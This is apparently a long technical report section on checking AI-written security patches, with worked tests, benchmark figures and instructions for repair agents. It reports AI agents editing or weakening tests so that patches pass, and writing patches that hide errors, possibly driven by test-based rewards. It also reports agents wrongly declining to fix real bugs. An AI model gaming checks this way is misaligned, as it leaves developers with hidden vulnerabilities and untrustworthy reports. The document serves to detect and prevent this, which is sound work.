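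The risk from model-written fixes is therefore an inference from separate findings. Models produce patches that hide errors and pass every test, and attackers can exploit the same logic in code written by people or by unknown authors. How often model-written patches create exploitable flaws depends on where they are used.

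## Testing a patch that already passes its tests

A reviewer can put a patch that passes its tests through six further checks, listed here roughly from least to most demanding: tests that require the code to refuse, inputs similar to the reported one, fault injection, comparison with a trusted fix, fuzzing, and human review. Each check catches patches that the others miss, and a patch that hides an error can still pass several of them.

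### Making sure that a pass counts

The reviewer should first restore the project's test files to their state before the patch, because an agent may have edited them. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe an agent that fixed a bug correctly and then rewrote an existing test. The developers' test changed the same lines, so the evaluation script could not insert it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. An agent that weakens or deletes a test can cause the opposite error, in which an incorrect patch passes.

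The reviewer should then run the PoC three times: on the original program, on the patched program, and again after removing the patch. The program should crash the first and third times but not the second. If it doesn't crash the third time, something other than the patch stopped the crash, such as a changed setting. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied this test to 23 patches written by a language model, 12 of them for exercise programs, and all 23 passed. Patches A to D would also pass, and the paper warns that its result does not measure correctness.

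A PoC that fails to run looks much like one that the patch has blocked, so a test script that counts a timeout or a failed build as "no crash" fails open. *P2Patch* therefore records one of three results, "reproduced", "blocked" or "inconclusive", and gives a patch no credit for an inconclusive run.

### Tests that require a refusal

Dana's original test checks only that the server does not return status 500. Two small changes make it much stronger:

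```python
def test_deleted_user_gets_no_document():
    browser = log_in(dana)
    delete_account(dana.id)
    response = browser.open("/documents/handbook")  # open to all members
    assert response.status != 500
    assert handbook.text not in response.body
```

This test rejects patches A and B. It would not reject patch B if the document were reserved for administrators, because patch B gives Dana the role "member" and would correctly refuse her that document.

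A patch that refused everybody would also pass, so the test needs a partner:

```python
def test_member_still_gets_document():
    browser = log_in(ravi)
    response = browser.open("/documents/handbook")
    assert handbook.text in response.body
```

Patches C and D pass both tests. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to look at what the server leaves behind, either in its sessions or in its log:

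```python
def test_deletion_ends_sessions():
    log_in(dana)
    delete_account(dana.id)
    assert sessions.count_for(dana.id) == 0

def test_stale_session_is_logged(caplog):
    browser = log_in(dana)
    accounts.delete(dana.id)        # leaves the session in place
    browser.open("/documents/handbook")
    assert "has no account" in caplog.text
```

Patch C fails both of these tests and patch D passes them. (`caplog`, in the Python test tool pytest, collects log messages.) The log test deletes the account directly because patch D's deletion routine would also remove the session, so the request would never reach the guard. Only somebody who has found the cause can write the session test. The log test requires less knowledge, since a team can have a general rule that every refusal caused by missing data is logged.

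Ordinary test suites rarely contain tests of this kind. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined repairs of applications that pass a language model's output to other components, such as a database. Between 27.1% and 44.4% of the failed repairs passed the regression tests, which check that existing features still work, but failed the security tests.

A language model can write the missing tests, but someone has to check them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 65 of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. The researchers closely examined six tests that another model had approved and found a mistake in each, such as a wrong import or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. The tests covered only eight tasks, so the rate may differ elsewhere.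 A new test should fail on the old code for the expected reason and pass on a fix the team trusts, if there is one.

### Inputs similar to the reported one

The next check is to test variations of the reported case. For Dana's bug, the reviewer could try a suspended account, an account deleted halfway through a request, and other functions that use a session. Posting a comment with Dana's old session still causes a server error under patches A, B and C, but not under patch D.

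Two studies from October 2026 show how many apparently successful security patches fail on such inputs. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they ran patches by three Claude models against the test that the developers had added with their own fix. These tests usually cover inputs close to the one that crashed.

| Model | Patches that stopped the PoC | Of these, failed the developers' test |
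|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 of 112 | 38 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 of 112 | 41 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 of 112 | 33 (32.7%) |

The projects' existing test suites barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. They passed 97.3% of the time with Sonnet 4.0's patches and 94.6% of the time with the two newer models' patches.

A patch can fail the developers' test without hiding an error. In one of the bugs, PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was an array. Le and colleagues compare the developers' fix with a more defensive one that raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. The defensive patch stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it also rejects a number paired with a string containing a number, which PHP allows. The function fails closed with a visible error, though programs that rely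 on such pairs would break. The 32.7% is therefore the share of patches that differ from what the maintainers wanted, and the share that suppress errors must be lower.

*P2Patch* describes a more demanding search, in which one agent attacks another agent's patch. The attacking agent found 68 bypasses across 41 of 101 runs, the 41% mentioned earlier. The researchers call that rate an upper limit on truly different bypasses, because nobody checked whether each new exploit used a different path or only a different form of the old one. With other models in both roles, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%.

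The researchers also wrote 324 exploits by hand, hid them from the repair tools, and used them to score the finished patches. Each exploit works on the original program and fails after the official fix. Using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and a single attempt at each repair, Claude Code blocked all the exploits for 65 of the 101 vulnerabilities. P2Patch, with the same model, blocked them all for 76. LoopRepair reported patches for 30 of 40 bugs, and each patch had passed LoopRepair's own check on one crashing input. Of the 39 bugs the researchers could score, only 10 had a patch that blocked every exploit.

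This check finds other routes to a known fault, but only those that a person or an agent thinks of. It seldom covers the failure of a component that the bug report doesn't mention, such as the database behind `find_user`.

### Fault injection at each new handler

For every handler, default or fallback that a patch adds, the reviewer can list the failures that might reach it and cause each one on purpose. In Python, pytest can replace a function for the length of one test:

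```python
def test_database_failure_opens_nothing(monkeypatch):
    browser = log_in(ravi)
    monkeypatch.setattr(server, "find_user", raise_database_error)
    response = browser.open("/documents/payroll")  # Ravi may not open this
    assert payroll.text not in response.body
```

Patch A sends Ravi the payroll. The other three patches let the exception through, and he gets a server error without the document.

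A component can fail by raising an exception, returning nothing, hanging, or returning half of the data, and a handler that deals with one of these may mishandle another. The reviewer should check whether the guarded action went ahead, whether somebody would learn of the failure, and what state the program is in afterwards. For the block list from the previous section, the test would make the lookup fail on the second name and then check that the old list is still complete.

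Patch D is worth testing the same way. Its deletion routine removes the account and then the sessions, so the reviewer can make the second step fail. The stale session then remains, but the guard in `can_open` still rejects it.

Fault injection takes little effort but is rarely used. None of the automatic checks in the comparison of Codex and Kumushi included it, so a patch with a broad catch around a failing component could have passed them all. Yuan and colleagues' study of catastrophic failures, described earlier, is the best evidence that fault injection is worth the effort.

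The method does not show whether the patch repairs the original defect, since patches B and C pass. It can also raise false alarms if the reviewer injects a failure that the real component cannot produce.

### Comparing program state with a trusted fix

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. A team that has a fix it trusts can compare a new patch with that fix instead of writing down the correct result for each input.

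AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, uses this method on C and C++ bugs found by fuzzing. The trial described here used 113 of the benchmark's 136 bugs, those whose cause lies within a single function. A simple repair program gave a language model the crash report and the source code of the functions on the crash stack, then let the model retry until the patched program compiled and no longer crashed on the original input. Each patch that passed was then fuzzed for ten minutes and compared with the developers' fix.

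The comparison works as follows:

1. Find the functions that the developers' fix and the model's patch changed, which may be different functions.
2. Record the chains of calls that lead to them, and find the closest function that the chains have in common.
3. Run both programs on inputs from the fuzzing, and stop each in the first function above that common point, after the patched code has returned.
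4. Use a debugger to read the arguments, local variables and return values there, and compare them.

Some values, such as memory addresses, change from run to run even without a patch. The script therefore runs each input three times and ignores values that vary. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name.

Security experts separately judged the 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived fuzzing, so the trial shows how well each stage worked.

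| Stage | Patches left | Share of the 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and no longer crashes on the original input | 73 | 100% |
| Survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 60% |
| Same program state as the developers' fix | 12 | 16% |
| Accepted by the experts | 5 | 7% |

The comparison rejected 32 of the 44 patches, and the experts rejected all of those too. It passed all five patches that the experts accepted, along with seven that they did not. It is therefore useful for ruling out bad patches, but passing it does not show that a patch is correct. Five correct patches are too few to show that the comparison never rejects a good one. If it wrongly rejected a quarter of all good patches, it would still pass all five about 24% of the time.

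Some of the seven wrong passes may come from how the script treats cases it cannot compare. If both programs time out, the script fails open by counting them as equal. For several bugs, the crashing input never reached the point in the developers' version where the script stops to read the values, so there was nothing to compare.

The models in the trial are old and the repair program was simple, so the 7% figure is weak evidence about current tools. Their patches failed far more often under fuzzing than Codex's did, even though they were fuzzed for ten minutes instead of 12 hours.

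Without a trusted fix, a reviewer can still run the old and patched programs on inputs that the old one handled correctly and check that the results match. This catches patches that break or remove a feature, as many of GenProg's did. It would show no difference between the old access check and patches A to D, because those patches change only what happens when something is missing or fails.

### Fuzzing from the PoC

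Fuzzing takes a lot of machine time but needs little attention once it is running. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it rejected 12% of the Codex patches that had passed the PoC and the tests. It is good at finding other ways to trigger the same memory error.

A fuzzer normally detects only crashes, sanitizer reports and hangs, so it misses invented values and wrongly granted permissions. Codex's patch for libsndfile passed 12 hours of fuzzing even though it accepted a malformed sound file and skipped some of its data. Error suppression makes a patch more likely to pass fuzzing because it removes the signal that the fuzzer detects.

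The team can make the failure detectable again by adding a rule that the program must never break. For the document server, the rule could be that only a session with an existing account receives a document. If the test program checks this rule after each request and crashes on a violation, a fuzzer that logs in, deletes accounts and opens documents in random order should soon trigger a crash with patches A and B.

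### The four patches under each check

| Check | A: "allowed" | B: default role | C: silent refusal | D: session removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test: no status 500 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Error returns when the patch is removed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deleted user gets no document open to members | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| Deletion ends the user's sessions | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes |
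| Stale session leaves a log entry | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes |
| Comment with the old session causes no server error | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes |
| Database failure opens no document | **Fails** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same as old code on requests that worked | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same as trusted fix (here patch D) | **Fails**: document sent | **Fails**: document sent | **Fails**: session kept, no log entry | Is the trusted fix |
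| Fuzzing `can_open` for crashes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fuzzing with the rule about existing accounts | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |

Patch C fails only on checks that examine the session, the log, or another function that encounters the stale session. A team that cares only about who can open documents could reasonably accept the patch for now and file a second bug report for the session.

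### Human review

Maintainers reject many patches that pass a benchmark's tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. They decided whether they would accept each patch without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

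The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and this time they accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, the scaled rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without scaling.

The gap does not measure how often patches suppress errors. The maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem. Only the last two are likely to include suppressed errors, and METR did not count those errors separately. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually respond to a reviewer's objections. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. METR says the result does not show a fundamental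 limit on what the models can do.

Human reviewers can also catch faulty patches that have survived automatic attacks. In the *P2Patch* experiments, two reviewers who did not know which model had written a patch looked for weakened security code, unintended changes and tampering with tests. They rejected 26 of the 92 GPT-5.6-luna patches that had passed the automatic checks, but only one of the 99 from Claude Haiku 4.5. The benefit of human review therefore depends heavily on which tool a team uses.

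A second language model is a weak substitute so far. In the studies by Bai and colleagues and by 1Password described earlier, model reviewers missed insecure patches or often disagreed with human judgments.

### A budget for 174 patches

In Wang and colleagues' figures, Codex produced 174 patches that passed the PoC and the tests, and 55 of them (32%) were not root-cause fixes.

| Step | Patches checked | Patches rejected | Cost |
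|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours of fuzzing each | 174 | 21 | 2,088 machine-hours |
| One reviewer, 16 minutes each | 153 | 34 | 41 working hours |
| Left as root-cause fixes | 119 | | |

The review takes about 72 minutes for each symptom fix it finds. Fuzzing saves the reviewer at most 5.6 hours (21 patches at 16 minutes each). Its main benefit is producing a crashing input, which settles an argument that reading the code might not.

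The 41-hour estimate is probably too low. It is based on 16 minutes per patch, a figure from a 2014 study in which people worked with automatically generated patches, and a reviewer who has to learn an unfamiliar project will need longer. The labels also came from a majority of three raters, who sometimes disagreed, so a single reviewer would sometimes reach a different verdict. Three reviews of each patch would take 122 hours.

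### What to look at first

A reviewer with ten hours can read about 37 of the 153 patches. If they choose at random, they should find about eight of the 34 symptom fixes. A better choice of patches could raise that number, but which symptom fixes they find matters more than how many.

Reviewers should therefore order patches first by the consequences of a mistake. Patches to code that controls permissions, payment amounts or memory writes come before patches to a report or a display, and code that strangers can reach comes before code that only administrators run. Within each group, the reviewer should start with patches that add a handler, a default or an early return, and run the refusal test and the fault injection before reading further. A patch that fails either check does not need a 16-minute review.

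Wang and colleagues suggest flagging symptom fixes automatically by looking for patches that change only functions on the crash stack. On its own, this would probably not help much. The forms they expect it to catch, which are crash-site guards, downstream guards and trigger blocks, make up 20 of the 34 Codex symptom fixes. But in the Firefox study mentioned earlier, about 60% of fixes also changed a function on the crash stack. If the same held for the 119 root-cause fixes here, a flag for any patch that touches the stack would mark about 71 of them. A reviewer would then read about 91 patches to find 20 symptom fixes, and that rate of 22% is the same as for patches chosen at random.

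Their full proposal also includes checking whether the patch changes any of the functions that probably produced the bad value. That might work better, but it needs a ranked list of those functions, like the one Kumushi produces, and nobody has yet measured how well it separates good patches from bad ones.

When reviewing a single patch, it helps to read the bug report and work out where the bad value arose before opening the diff, as the raters in Wang and colleagues' study did. A reviewer who starts with the diff sees its explanation first, and a condition at the crash site can look convincing until they ask what produced the missing value.

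### Why no finite set of tests settles the matter

A test shows what a program does on one input, and most programs accept far more inputs than anybody can try. For any finite list of tests, a patch could pass them all and give the wrong answer on every other input. Trigger blocks come close to this, since they reject only inputs shaped like the known PoC. No tool can solve this problem in general, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

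More testing still reduces the doubt, and for random inputs we can calculate by how much. If 300 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use all give the right result, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. (If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tries would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) This is useful for an ordinary bug but of little use against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that works.

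In *P2Patch*, an attacking agent had up to four rounds to find a bypass, each against a newly strengthened patch. It found one in 41% of the first rounds, 37% of the second, 53% of the third and 50% of the fourth. Only eight runs reached the fourth round, so the last figures are rough, but the rate did not clearly fall. In four runs, the agent was still finding bypasses when its rounds ran out. A search that finds no bypass shows only that one agent failed to find one within a limited budget.

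Reading the code can sometimes check a patch for every input at once. In patches C and D, `can_open` can return "allowed" only through the last line, which compares a real user's role with the document's list. A reviewer can see this in a few seconds, and it holds for every session and document as long as `find_user` returns the right account. Patch A can also return "allowed" in a second way, which successful requests would never reveal while the database works. Keeping functions that make security decisions small makes them easier to check this way.

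### The limits of the developers' patch as a reference

Several of these checks treat the developers' fix as correct, but it may be incomplete. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three cases from well-known Python projects. An incomplete fix in PyYAML, which reads configuration files, later allowed attackers to run code. The image library Pillow and the web framework Django each needed another fix for a similar reason.

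*P2Patch* looked for such gaps systematically and found, for 40 of its 101 vulnerabilities, at least one exploit that worked both before and after the official fix. This share is far above the 7% rate of incomplete security patches that Li and colleagues quote, probably because *P2Patch* went looking for gaps. The paper calls these exploits candidate gaps because the projects did not confirm most of them. Developers later closed 14, one of them about nine and a half years after the original fix.

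One example is plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives for the Java build tool Maven. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the intended folder. The 2016 fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path, but it compared them as plain text, so it also allowed files in a neighbouring folder whose longer name began the same way. The developers corrected the comparison in 2025. Until then, a tool that scored patches against the official fix would have accepted patches with the same mistake and might have marked a stricter patch as wrong.

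The same can happen with the document server. Suppose the company had merged patch C and somebody later proposed patch D. An automatic check against the official fix would reject D, the better patch, because unlike C it deletes sessions and writes to the log.

The developers' tests have a similar limit. Le and colleagues included only bugs for which the developers had added a meaningful test, so their sample favours well-maintained projects. A test can also require one particular design even when other designs would be equally safe.

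When the new patch and the developers' fix treat an input differently, the reviewer should therefore look at that input and decide which program is right. If only the new patch rejects it, the reviewer should find out whether any legitimate user needs it to be accepted. If only the new patch accepts it, the reviewer should presume that the patch is wrong unless there is evidence that the input should be accepted.

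## Getting a repair agent to fix the cause

Checking patches one by one takes a lot of work, so a team would rather have a repair agent that writes fewer bad ones. Researchers have blamed symptom patching on rewards that depend on passing tests, too little practice at removing code, and agents editing the wrong place. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes to error suppression, or tested by itself the most obvious remedy, telling the agent to fix the root cause.

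### Rewards for passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's successful attempts at many tasks. If success means passing tests, a patch that hides an error earns the same reward as a real repair whenever both pass. This may well be why models suppress errors, but it is a conjecture.

ETH SRI, a research lab at ETH Zurich, suggests a related cause, which is that models have earned rewards for producing patches but not for concluding that no patch is necessary. The lab gave nine models 235 reports of bugs that the projects had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the program alone. The Claude models and GLM-5 did so about half the time, and most of the others did so less than 30% of the time. The lab did not test its explanation by training a model differently, and a person who receives a bug report also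 tends to assume that the bug exists.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the reward explanation with an experiment in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. They trained Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter open model, to write both a patch and a test for it, and compared different rewards from the same starting point. They measured the results on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training.

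| Reward | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Correct patches among those the model's own test accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Only for patches that pass the benchmark's tests | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Also for tests that reject known wrong patches | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding correct patches alone hardly improved the model's tests. Before reinforcement learning, the median test had no assertions comparing a result with the expected one. Such a test can fail only if the program crashes, so any patch that hides the error will pass it. After training with the full reward, the median test had 11 assertions.

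The experiment shows that the choice of reward changes how well a model checks its own work. It doesn't show that rewards created the habit, and it didn't measure how many patches suppressed an error.

### Too little practice at removing code

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that training gives models too little practice at deleting code. They point to psychological research in which people also preferred adding things to removing them, and to a similar bias in English text, which models learn from.

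To see whether training could change the habit, the researchers trained two versions of a small model with 7 billion parameters. The training data for both contained the same mixture of code, but the second version's data also included 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of the total text. They tested both versions on three general benchmarks and on CanItDelete, their benchmark of 200 tasks from real projects in which the only correct change is to delete code.

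| | Without the deletion examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: solved | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: left some of the code in place | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: deleted it all but made other wrong changes | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench | 39.3% | 39.1% |

The second model left code in place 13.9 percentage points less often. About half of that improvement came from correct edits. In the rest, the model removed the right code but usually deleted too much, which is also how GenProg deleted libtiff's security check.

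The gain of 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified is encouraging but hard to interpret. Some of it may come from extra practice at repair in general, because 2,821 of the added examples were complete repairs to real projects. The researchers trained only one small model, and they averaged three test runs without reporting how much the runs varied. The result also does not prove that a shortage of examples caused the habit, because extra practice can improve a skill whatever the reason for the weakness.

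### Looking in the wrong place

Wang and colleagues designed Kumushi around the idea that repair agents miss the root cause because they end up in the wrong part of the code. Their evidence is the preliminary study of 24 bugs that PatchAgent could not fix. In 18 cases, PatchAgent missed the right place or drifted away from it. In the other 6, it stayed in the right place but wrote patches that did not compile or did not stop the crash.

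None of the 24 bugs ended with a patch that passed, so the study explains why the agent failed, not why an agent hides errors. The study also defined the right place as the one the developers had changed, which may not be where the bad value arose. Codex's libsndfile patch is a more direct example, though only a single case. The agent identified the missing check but skipped the bad writes instead.

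A repair agent can also edit the right function but leave in lines that the developers removed. Of the lines that developers had removed, the five models in Ebrahimi and colleagues' comparison deleted only about half, although they edited the function, class or module containing the line in 68% to 74% of cases.

Searching more widely does not help much unless the agent uses test results to decide where to look next. When Mohsin and colleagues sent each attempt to a different likely location chosen in advance, the agent fixed 210 of 500 bugs, slightly fewer than the 213 it fixed by simply trying again. It fixed 225 when it avoided a location only after a test run gave evidence against it.

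### Telling the agent to fix the cause

Kumushi's instructions rank three kinds of repair:

1. Make sure that an error reaches code that can handle it, and add missing checks.
2. Correct the logic that creates or accepts the bad value.
3. Guard the crash site only if the cause cannot be found.

The instructions also require the agent to reject invalid input with an error instead of clamping it, and to state where the root cause is before editing. If a good fix does not compile, the agent must correct the compile error rather than switch to a simpler patch that masks the symptom.

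This is sensible advice, but Wang and colleagues did not test Kumushi without it, so its effect is unknown. The ban on clamping did not eliminate the practice. Kumushi and Codex each produced four symptom fixes that masked a bad value, although only Kumushi had the rule. Four patches each are too few to show that the rule had no effect.

The agent must also stop at the first patch that passes the automatic checks, even if it is a symptom fix, and this instruction may work against the ranking.

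Mohsin and colleagues wrote a stricter root-cause strategy that requires the agent to reproduce the failure, trace it back to the line where the program's state first goes wrong, and state the cause as a claim about specific lines. The agent must then predict which inputs will fail and check that prediction before it edits anything. The strategy forbids ignoring exceptions, using a default or a clamp to hide a bad calculation, and writing a special case for the reported input.

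The paper gives no result for this strategy alone. It was one of eight, and the agent tried every bug once under each. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 305 of the 500 bugs (61.0%). No single strategy fixed more than that, and getting 305 correct fixes from the eight attempts would require already knowing which attempt was right for each bug. A single attempt without a special strategy fixed 189 bugs (37.8%), so the root-cause strategy could be better or worse than no strategy.

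The researchers tested a related prompt separately. After the agent submitted a patch, it had to review its work up to three times, assuming the patch was wrong. The prompt listed swallowed exceptions, clamped values and special cases as symptom fixes to reject. The agent fixed 184 bugs, five fewer than with a single attempt, and needed about 4.6 times as many steps. It changed nothing in 78% to 85% of the reviews.

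This is the best available evidence that a ban on suppression has little effect when the agent checks its own compliance. However, the benchmark scored fixes by its tests, so the reviews may have removed some hidden errors that the tests would not have caught.

### Telling the agent what to delete

Ebrahimi and colleagues used their deletion benchmark to find out which kind of instruction helps. They gave five models the complete file and added one more piece of help at each of four levels:

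- an ordinary request that describes what to remove;
- an explicit instruction to delete the code and not work around it;
- a pointer to the region of the file;
- the exact lines to delete.

The explicit instruction changed the success rate by -2.5 to +2.5 points, depending on the model, and the pointer added at most 7 points. Only the exact lines helped every model, by 6.5 to 31.5 points. With those lines, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 97.7% of its tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 80.5%.

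| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary request | Exact lines given |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| Left some of the code in place | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Deleted it all but made other wrong changes | 16.0% | 16.5% |

Giving the agent the exact lines to delete mostly fixed incomplete deletion but did nothing about the other wrong changes. Those lines are also rarely available, because anyone who can list them has already done much of the repair. Every task in the experiment asked for a deletion, but bug reports seldom do, so the agent usually has to decide for itself that code should be removed. The experiment did not measure how prompts affect that decision.

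### Running the test without the patch

Mohsin and colleagues got their best result without extra training by making the agent check its test as well as its patch. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug and runs it twice, once with the patch and once after undoing it. If the test passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so the agent gets no credit and tries another location.

This method, combined with the project's own tests and a rule for stopping early, fixed 264 of the 500 bugs (52.8%). Eight independent attempts per bug fixed 234 (46.8%) and took about twice as many steps. The method fixed 237 when the researchers left out the run without the patch.

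The second run exposes tests that check nothing, but it can't expose a patch that hides the error, so the agent still needs a test for the correct result.

### Google's filters

A team can also leave the agent unchanged and show developers fewer of its patches. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes putting one filter before an internal repair agent at Google and another after it.

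The filter before the agent is a language model that reads a bug's title and description and estimates the chance that the agent can fix it. It gives higher estimates to clear reports that name the faulty code and suggest a small, local fix. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent does not attempt a fix.

After the agent writes its patches, a filter discards those that fail the build or the tests. For each remaining patch, a language model describes what a correct fix should do, using the bug report and the original text of the files the patch changed. The model then scores the patch against this description.

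The researchers tried both filters on 174 human-reported bugs. The agent attempted each bug 20 times, and a patch counted as correct if it passed a test the agent had not seen.

| Filters | Bugs left | Chance that a patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Before the agent only | 39 | 21% |
| Both, keeping every patch the model approves | 33 | 29% |
| Both, keeping the top quarter by score | 25 | 35% |
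| Both, keeping the top tenth by score | 12 | 53% |

If a developer reviewed one patch per bug without filters, about 20 of the 174 patches would be correct and as many as 154 wrong. With the strictest setting, about 6 would be correct and 6 wrong. The filters greatly reduce reviewing but discard about two thirds of the correct patches.

Used separately, the filter before the agent raised the success rate by up to 13 points and the filter after it by up to 15. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) report a gain of 39 points for the combination in the full paper, but 29 in the abstract published with the conference version. The two figures probably use different baselines. The success rate of 53% at the strictest setting is 39 points above the 14% for patches that only passed the build and tests. It is 29 points above the 24% for the first filter alone when attempts that produced no patch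 are excluded.

The results for null-pointer crashes matter more here, because a guard at the crash site is an easy way to stop one. The researchers used 198 automatic reports of these crashes in Java programs, and either they or the owners of the code judged the patches. Keeping only the top tenth by score raised the acceptance rate from 38% to 62%. Keeping every patch that the model approved made little difference. The paper does not show how many of the rejected patches were guards or hid an error.

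The filter helped less with 50 sanitizer-reported bugs, where every patch had already passed a test that reproduced the bug. It raised the chance that a patch was acceptable from 50% to 62%. A developer who read four unfiltered patches had a 74% chance of finding a good one. The researchers suspect that patches that pass such a test, including error-suppressing ones, are harder for a model to judge.

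In reviews of patches for the 174 bugs, a model that read the complete record of the agent's work approved 64% of the wrong patches, while a model that used the description of a correct fix approved 28%. A reviewing model should therefore work out what the fix must do before it sees the agent's argument. This method can still fail because the description is based on the files that the agent chose to edit. If the agent edited the wrong file, the description may be about the wrong file too.

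### Agents that decline too readily

ETH SRI also tried to stop agents from patching bugs that no longer exist. Its prompt asked the agent to check whether the bug was still there, try to reproduce it, and change the code only if it could. GPT-5.4 mini then correctly left the code alone in 77% of cases, up from 24%. It did so in only 30% of cases when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug before patching but didn't give it the option of making no change. Neither prompt reduced the model's score on ordinary bugs.

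But the option to decline also caused agents to leave real bugs unfixed when the code already contained a failed fix. The lab inserted wrong patches written by a weaker model, GPT-5.4 nano, and asked the agents to fix the bug or report that it was resolved. Every bug still needed a repair, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%.

An earlier patch that hides the error could make this mistake especially likely. If someone reports Dana's bug again after patch A is applied, an agent that opens the page will get a document and no server error, and may close the report. This is an inference, because ETH SRI did not report how many of its wrong patches hid an error.

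### Instructions for a repair agent

These instructions combine the measures that have some support with ordinary good practice. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. **Reproduce the failure before editing. If the bug is already fixed, say so and change nothing.** ETH SRI's prompt raised correct abstention from 24% to 77% in one model.
2. **If the failure does not occur, look for an earlier patch and test whether the program now gives the right result.** This is untested. It is meant to prevent the 70% and 94% error rates that followed wrong earlier fixes.
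3. **Name the line where the bad value first arises, and predict which other inputs will fail.** Mohsin and colleagues' strategy requires this, but they give no separate result for it.
4. **Reject bad input with an error. Do not catch every exception, invent a default or clamp a value to stop a crash.** This is untested on its own. A similar list in the self-review prompt did not increase the number of bugs fixed.
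5. **If a check that protects something cannot run, refuse the action and log the original error.** This is untested as an instruction to an agent. The reason for it is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default.
6. **Write a test for the correct result, and run it with and without the patch.** Leaving out the run without the patch cut the number of bugs fixed from 264 to 237. Whether asking for the correct result reduces suppression is untested.
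7. **Delete the lines listed here and change nothing else.** This applies only when somebody knows the lines. Listing them raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made other wrong changes in 16.5% of tasks.
8. **If you cannot find the cause, report that, and label any guard you add as a symptom fix.** This is untested. It gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without pretending that the defect is gone, though an agent may use it too often.
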